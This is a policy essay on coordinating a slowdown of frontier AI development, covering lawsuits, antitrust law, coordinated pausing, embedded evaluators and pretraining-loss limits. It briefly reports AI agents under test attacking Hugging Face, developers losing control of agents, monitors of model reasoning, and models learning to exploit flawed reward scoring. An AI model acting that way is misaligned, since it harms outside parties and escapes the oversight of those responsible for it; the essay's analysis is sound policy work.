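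Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and within days several chief executives called for a slowdown. It is hard to say how much Coxon contributed to those calls, because AI models had broken into outside companies' systems over the summer and employees had already petitioned for tools to slow down.

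The clearest effects of staff pressure so far have been on lobbying. Curi reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI attributed its positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. Neither change required it to train models more slowly.

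Companies can also punish employees. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers feared the firings would discourage others from speaking up. Korbak said the company told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating one of OpenAI's security incidents. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but it gave few details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, employees who deal with evaluators and rival companies may now be more careful about what they share.

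An employee can also use resignation as pressure only once, because someone who leaves can no longer object to later decisions from inside. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain will be less worried on average. A hundred simultaneous resignations might stop a training run, but each of the hundred would do better to stay while the other 99 left. Their pay adds to this incentive to stay, since an employee with shares or options stands to gain a lot from the company's growth. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

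### Investors, insurers, suppliers and customers

Investors can refuse to put up money or vote against a company's directors. Most have little reason to punish racing, because they invested for growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's concern about AI had not led him to delay Anthropic's share sale. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep top researchers, so this investor was passing on pressure from employees. Investors who own shares across the economy have a stronger reason to act, since an AI disaster could damage everything else they hold. But many of them invest through funds that follow an index, and those funds can't easily sell their shares in one company.

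Insurers charge more for greater danger. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies. A company with such an exclusion has to pay for its AI-related mistakes itself. However, a rich developer can go without insurance unless a law or a customer requires it. No policy would cover a catastrophe that killed millions, and a developer cannot pay more than it owns, so a premium would reflect only a small part of the possible harm.

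Chip and cloud companies have more power over developers but even less reason to use it. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them, so either could slow a developer down badly, but their profits depend on the race. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and own stakes in it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, so each would reduce the value of its own investment by cutting its developer off. No chip or cloud supplier has publicly cut off a frontier developer for being reckless. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but that was a government decision aimed at a rival country.

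Customers can leave more easily, since competing models can do most of the same things. But they judge a company mainly by its product, which a dangerous training run may not affect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or the availability of its service. The attack harmed another company, so a customer who cared only about ChatGPT had no reason to leave.

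### Courts and regulators

Public officials partly solve the problem of who pays to punish a developer, because punishing is part of their job. A state attorney general, for example, has a budget for lawsuits and may win votes by filing them.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California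 Attorney General's Office said the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It seeks an order from the San Francisco Superior Court requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks any profits from those practices and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but $5 billion if it instead counted a million misled users. The case has just begun, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

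Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) in the same court, asking for much more. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want an order barring the five from further developing their most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from conducting research into more capable ones on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

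Their complaint relies on the same two areas of law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it calls five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence, letting AI recursively improve itself, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

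Private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms the models could cause, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That argument has a fair chance because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one in a 2023 case between a medical association and the insurer Aetna. The nonprofits will find it harder to persuade a judge to stop the work of five of the world's largest AI developers when no legislature has forbidden it.

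The nonprofits' suit has an advantage over California's as a way of slowing a race. An order against OpenAI alone could give its lead to an equally careless rival, whereas an order against all five companies would leave their relative positions much the same, though Chinese developers would be free to continue. But a suit against one careless company gives the others a reason to be careful, which a suit against all of them does not.

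The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Their complaint cites Amodei's statement that AI's future has about a one-in-four chance of going "really, really badly". If such statements help plaintiffs win, executives may stop making them. Rivals and the public would then know less about how dangerous the companies think their work is.

Other states are using the courts too. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September it asked the judge to halt the company's development of new models unless someone outside the company oversees it (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). That motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models. The pause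 began on 20 September, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), so Florida's request didn't cause it. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to users. They want the company barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

Legislatures have also set penalties. New York's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's limit, and up to $3 million for later ones. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. Nobody coordinated these amounts, but a company that sells in all three places has to follow all three sets of rules. These rules mostly punish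 a developer for failing to assess, manage or report risks, so a company that did all three properly could still race ahead.

Officials may also disagree about whether a law covers what happened. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, and Bot Mutiny noted that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies.

### When officials punish restraint

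The heaviest penalty a customer has publicly imposed on a frontier developer was for refusing to drop safety limits. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts permit any lawful use. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion.

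The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August, a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

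Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse wrote that day that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

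The government's argument is serious, because a military that depends on a model needs to know that its maker won't change or withhold it in a crisis. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models created a risk. Anthropic's limits also applied to how customers use a model, not to how fast it is developed. Still, other developers could see what happened to a company that put a safety principle above a large customer's demands. A government that thinks it is in a race with China could do the same to a developer that slows down.

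Private parties can punish restraint too. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Plaintiffs are now suing all four companies both for racing and for allegedly agreeing not to race. As in the cities where people fined generous players, a developer that can be penalized either way may be no safer if it holds back.

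### Sabotage between states

A California court or an American customer can do little to a developer backed by a foreign government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states can deter each other from seeking lasting dominance through superintelligent AI by threatening sabotage. If one state seemed close to gaining it, the others would disrupt the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

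A threatened state wouldn't wait for others to punish the offender, because it would be protecting itself. The main objection is that it might not know when to strike. Unlike a nuclear launch, progress toward superintelligence is gradual and partly hidden in software, so a state could act too late or attack a project that didn't threaten it. In the climate experiments, groups failed to cooperate when they didn't know where the danger began. Similar uncertainty weakens deterrence, and a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

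### Do monitors need penalties behind them?

Amodei has offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's, and has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf, writing in Tech Policy Press, replied that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that monitoring works because large fines may follow. Without a government requirement and the threat of fines, he expects the monitors to end up serving the companies' interests. If evaluators earn much less than the engineers beside them, he argues, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in the company. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

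The California case offers some support for Karpf. If Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI reported about three times as many incidents to investigators with legal powers as it had disclosed to the public. The two counts may define an incident differently, but a company facing a subpoena has much less freedom to choose its definition. Korbak's account of his dismissal, if accurate, also suggests that a company can limit what an invited evaluator learns by disciplining employees who talk to the evaluator.

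Karpf's own example complicates the argument, though, because American law already regulated auditors when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts. Securities regulators could fine the firm, but that threat did not keep it independent of a client that paid it well. After prosecutors charged it in 2002, clients left in large numbers, and it had largely collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later. The state's charges set off the punishment, but most of it came from clients leaving. An evaluator's report could similarly prompt an AI company's customers, investors and staff to leave, but only if the evaluator can publish it without the company's permission.

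Karpf also goes too far in suggesting that monitoring can't work without government force. In the experiment by Ostrom and colleagues, groups that chose their own fines did very well with no government involved, and groups with no fines still gained a good deal from one conversation. How much monitoring must be backed by penalties depends on which game the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a monitor can only record a breach for someone else to punish, but in an assurance game, a monitor that every developer believes could be enough to stop the race.

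## How could rivals come to believe that the others will hold back?

A monitor can reassure developers only once they have started to hold back, and each may be waiting for another to start. Talking might help, but American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Even if developers solved both problems, they would still need a way to check on one another without revealing their research.

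### Waiting for everyone else

Several company leaders have said they would hold back if others did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said, when asked, that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. At the same meeting, Amodei said that if China couldn't buy advanced chips, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was confident they could work it out. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

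Leaders who sincerely say they would stop if others did are in an assurance game, but their statements give rivals little to act on. The leaders don't specify what would count as stopping or when it would happen. Their conditions also differ. Hassabis was asked about a case in which every company and country would stop, while Anthropic mentioned only developers near the frontier. In Granovetter's terms, each leader's threshold for stopping is roughly all of the others, so nobody stops first.

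In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recalls that tens of thousands of people signed it but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Conditional pledges can get stuck in the same way. Suppose one developer promises to stop training once its rival has stopped, and the rival promises the same. Both can keep their promises forever without either stopping. They would do better to make each promise depend on the other's promise. If each publishes a pledge to stop on 1 March provided the other has published the same pledge by then, both have to stop on that date.

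A pledge also needs a condition that outsiders can check. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The charter suggested a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, so no rival could count on the promise.

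Anthropic's June essay, as Felstead quotes it, lists more demanding requirements for a credible pause. Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need a trigger for the pause, a condition for ending it and an adjudicator. The leaders' public statements specify none of this beyond a rough idea of who should take part.

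### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract lets people avoid going first, because the commitment they sign takes effect only when enough others have signed. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, charging a project's backers only if the project reaches its funding target.

Suppose six developers would each prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but would rather race than slow down alone. A contract that takes effect only when all six have signed makes it safe to sign early, because no developer has to slow down unless the other five have also signed.

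The required number of signatures is hard to choose. If all six must sign, a single refusal blocks the contract. If five are enough, the sixth can stay out and race against five slower rivals. Any developer that wants that position has a reason to let the others sign first.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a rule of this kind. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a strong bargaining position. Russia ratified it in late 2004. AI developers could likewise count shares of computing power as well as signatures, so that several small developers couldn't meet the quorum without the largest ones. But each of the largest might then be able to demand something for signing.

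A contract that a court can enforce is a binding agreement. If it takes effect only when every developer signs, even developers in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to sign, because one refusal would leave them all racing. Without enforcement, the contract only spares each developer from having to commit first. Developers will then keep it only if they are in an assurance game and believe that the others are keeping it too.

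### Why private reassurance may not be enough

Executives could try to reassure each other privately that they will hold back. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which such reassurance fails, and the game can be adapted to two developers.

There is a 50% chance that developer A is willing to hold back. If it is, its computer automatically sends a message to developer B. B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Each developer will hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will.

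If B receives nothing, there is a 91% chance that A is unwilling, so B races. If A is willing but gets no confirmation, either its own message got lost (a 10% chance) or B's reply did (a 9% chance). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case B will race, so A races too. If B receives the first message but no answer to its confirmation, it faces the same calculation about A. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so both race however many messages get through.

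After 50 messages, each developer knows that A is willing to hold back, knows that the other knows it, and so on through many layers. But A's willingness is still not common knowledge, because the number of layers is finite. Real executives don't reason this far, and two who had exchanged 50 friendly messages would probably trust each other. Still, a public announcement avoids the problem, since everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it.

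The White House accord of September 2026 was an announcement of this sort. The heads of the companies sat around one table with the president, as Basu described, so each knew that the others had joined. But the one-page text called for "four layers of controls and auditing" and did not limit anyone's pace. The accord usefully made it common knowledge that all the companies had accepted outside evaluators, but it did not establish that any of them would slow down. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

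### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for stopping together comes from Alaga and Schuett's 2023 paper, *Coordinated pausing*. It proposes that developers stop when a test finds something dangerous, rather than on a date fixed in advance.

The plan has five steps. A developer tests its frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. If the model fails, the developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and withholds related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models. During the pause, the first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett thought might need to be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

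The plan comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the pause.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Only whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
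| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start, because it is close to what developers already do. It can also adapt quickly if models turn out to be more or less dangerous than expected. But a developer could run the tests in a way that keeps its model below the danger threshold, and a single developer that ignored the scheme might cause severe harm. Alaga and Schuett preferred each of the other versions to this one.

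A pausing agreement would give developers a contract to rely on, with an independent arbitrator for disputes. However, courts often order a party that breaks a contract to pay damages rather than do what it promised. A developer that expected to earn $10 billion by continuing might willingly pay a $1 billion penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggested large penalties tied to revenue, though they doubted that developers would sign a binding agreement.

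They thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both desirable and realistic. Every developer would face the same tests and threshold. Each would also learn about a rival's failure from a source that all the others trusted, and know that the others had received the same notice, which brings the developers close to common knowledge. But each would have to let one organization halt work worth billions of dollars. Careless testing could also be dangerous, because the auditor has to try to bring out the behavior it fears.

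A legal requirement would probably get the most compliance, and it is the only version in which an elected government takes part in the decision. But laws take time to pass, companies may lobby to weaken them, and regulators may be reluctant to use them.

Several problems affect every version. A leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold up its competitors, and one that had fallen behind could do so to catch up. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms during a pause and then make a sudden jump when it ended. Even safety work can contribute to that jump, since some techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable.

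Alaga and Schuett were not very worried that a pause in the United States would let China catch up. They expected that pauses would be short, that Chinese companies would lack chips, and that fear of the Communist Party would discourage those companies from building frontier language models. Chinese developers are now close behind, so at least the last of these reasons looks much weaker than it did in 2023.

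The danger threshold is the hardest part of the plan to settle, and Alaga and Schuett left it open. Depending on where a shared threshold was set, the cyberattack result that put OpenAI's Astra model at the company's highest level might have stopped work on similar models across the industry, but OpenAI's framework applied only to OpenAI.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two petrol station owners break it if they phone each other and settle on a price, but not if each watches the other's sign and sets the same price. The Supreme Court has held that parallel behavior is not illegal by itself, and since 2007 it has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement.

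Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead warned that a court might treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, since rivals would be promising each other not to build or release new models.

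Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defense. In 1978, an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thought that courts might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But a company that relied on such leniency could spend years in court and have to pay three times the damages. State attorneys general could sue it even if federal officials chose not to.

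Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more believable to other developers, but a plaintiff could use them as evidence of an agreement. To reduce the legal risk, Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers commit independently without discussing it, leave any plan to pause out of their warnings to each other, and avoid retaliating against those that don't take part. Developers that followed this advice would give up most of what makes cooperation work in the experiments and models.

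Separate public pledges are safer, but a conditional pledge carries some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival never agrees. In 2010 it accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks to investors on a conference call. U-Haul settled without admitting wrongdoing. A promise to slow down if rivals do the same has a similar form, though officials might well consider its purpose.

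The law on sharing information depends on similar details. In 1921, the Supreme Court ruled against a group of hardwood producers who exchanged detailed reports on their output and sales while their association urged them not to overproduce. Four years later, it allowed flooring manufacturers to circulate and publish combined figures on past business. An AI company that publishes test results for models it has already trained is more like the flooring manufacturers. If several companies shared such results privately while urging one another to stay below a limit, they would be more like the hardwood producers.

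Each developer could sign a contract only with a mutual auditor, which Felstead considered easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court could treat the separate contracts as a single arrangement.

Company leaders disagree about whether they need government help to coordinate. Amodei has asked for it, while Altman thinks the companies need no exemption from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objects to giving them a waiver. Whether they need help depends on what they want to do. Altman's view seems reasonable for separate announcements and published measurements, but a pause with agreed terms and inspectors would be much riskier without help. Smaller competitors have good reason to distrust a waiver, since the leading companies could use a common limit to protect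 their position or to spend less on competing with one another. Felstead opposed a general exemption too, and wanted a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

There has been little official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry into the subject, and several commenters had asked them to protect safety work among AI labs. Felstead urged them to state when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. In a similar statement in 2014, they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such statements reassure companies about federal enforcement, but they don't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

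The plaintiffs who sued four AI companies in September for allegedly agreeing to slow down will have to prove that the companies agreed. The companies endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another, which may raise suspicion, but rivals can also respond separately to the same news. Companies can avoid this legal risk by asking Congress for a mandatory limit, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. If Congress passed a limit, obeying it would not be conspiring with competitors.

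### An evaluator inside the company

Even if developers found a lawful way to promise restraint, each would still want to know whether the others were keeping the promise. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, could check this and tell the others without revealing that developer's secrets.

Rivals would need to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be holding back or cheating, and the evaluator clears 90% of honest developers but also 20% of cheats. If the evaluator cleared the rival, the developer's confidence that the rival was holding back would rise to 82%. That is just enough for a developer that has to be 80% sure before it holds back too. If the evaluator cleared 30% of cheats, the developer's confidence would reach only 75%, and it would still do better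 to race.

METR came close to playing this role at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The access was unusually deep, but it was for one assessment, and a monitor of a lasting slowdown would need continuing access.

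METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

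Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had promised to return to its earlier pace, the lowest result would suggest that it had nearly kept its promise, and the highest that it had flagrantly broken it. An evaluator might therefore need a promise that is simpler to check, such as one not to do training runs above a certain size.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in AI R&D, and found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. News like this could make promises harder to keep, because a developer that expects the race to end soon has less to fear from later punishment.

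METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say where its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

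Anthropic's reason is good and applies to any check on an AI company, because the evidence that would best convince a rival may also be what the rival most needs to catch up. Rivals therefore have to trust the evaluator's conclusions without seeing all the evidence. This is easier if the same evaluator, such as METR, checks all the companies, since each then relies on it as much as the others do. It also helps if the evaluator sometimes reaches conclusions that the company it is checking dislikes.

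Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

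The difference mattered because Anthropic's own policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival that had seen only the public report could not have known how close the judgement was.

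### Pretraining loss as a shared yardstick

Evaluators would find their job easier if developers agreed on what to measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their progress by pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts unseen text.

A base model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so that model would have a perplexity of 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki's figures are logarithms of perplexity,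 so they are losses.

overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%. He doesn't know what they will be, and suspects that developers may not be testing for them.

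He proposed that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Further limits would follow. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage and notes that OpenAI staff quickly explained that it was not yet a specific proposal.

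The idea supplies a trigger and an end condition, both of which are on Anthropic's list for a credible pause. It leaves open who would check the measurements and who would decide that monitoring had improved enough.

Developers may not have long to settle this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses the losses OpenAI published for 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, instead of nearly three years at the older rate.

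The shape of the curve may be partly due to how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledged its test set was small. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the acceleration, but he also noted that the figures might not account for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens.

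Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called this "responding in kind". The exchange was small and neither company slowed down, but each gave its rival useful information without a contract, and Anthropic did so because OpenAI had.

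### Comparing one lab with another

A common limit needs numbers that are comparable across companies, and the published ones are not. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model has a loss of 1.00 per token. If the other splits it into 130, its model has a loss of 0.77 per token and seems far more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

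Each company also measured its models on its own code, so their slopes can be compared but not their levels, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. A single public test set would make the levels comparable, but developers could train on it. An evaluator they all trust could instead keep a secret collection of text, run every company's base models on it and announce only whether each was above or below the limit. This would protect the companies' secrets better than publishing their curves.

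Developers could still manipulate the result. Companies usually want their models to look better on a test than they are, but under a limit they would want them to look worse. Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss rises without making the model weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Zach Stein-Perlman raised a similar objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures were even easier to game.

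### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model far more capable without changing the base model's loss. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. The contrast is sharper among OpenAI's models, which oaoage also lists.

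| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points. The measure looks better over a longer period, since Pachocki's latest models have much lower losses and much greater abilities. But a limit has to work for the next model, and a developer could stay within this one for a year or more while its models kept improving.

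Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of teaching models to pursue the wrong goals. A model trained on a task with flawed scoring can learn to exploit the flaw. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI development more dangerous even if every company obeyed it.

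These problems don't rule out Pachocki's idea, because he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan suggested that these could include a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are more directly related to the dangers a slowdown is meant to address, but they are harder to measure. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up AI research, and could rule out neither a 1.3-fold speed-up nor a 3-fold one.

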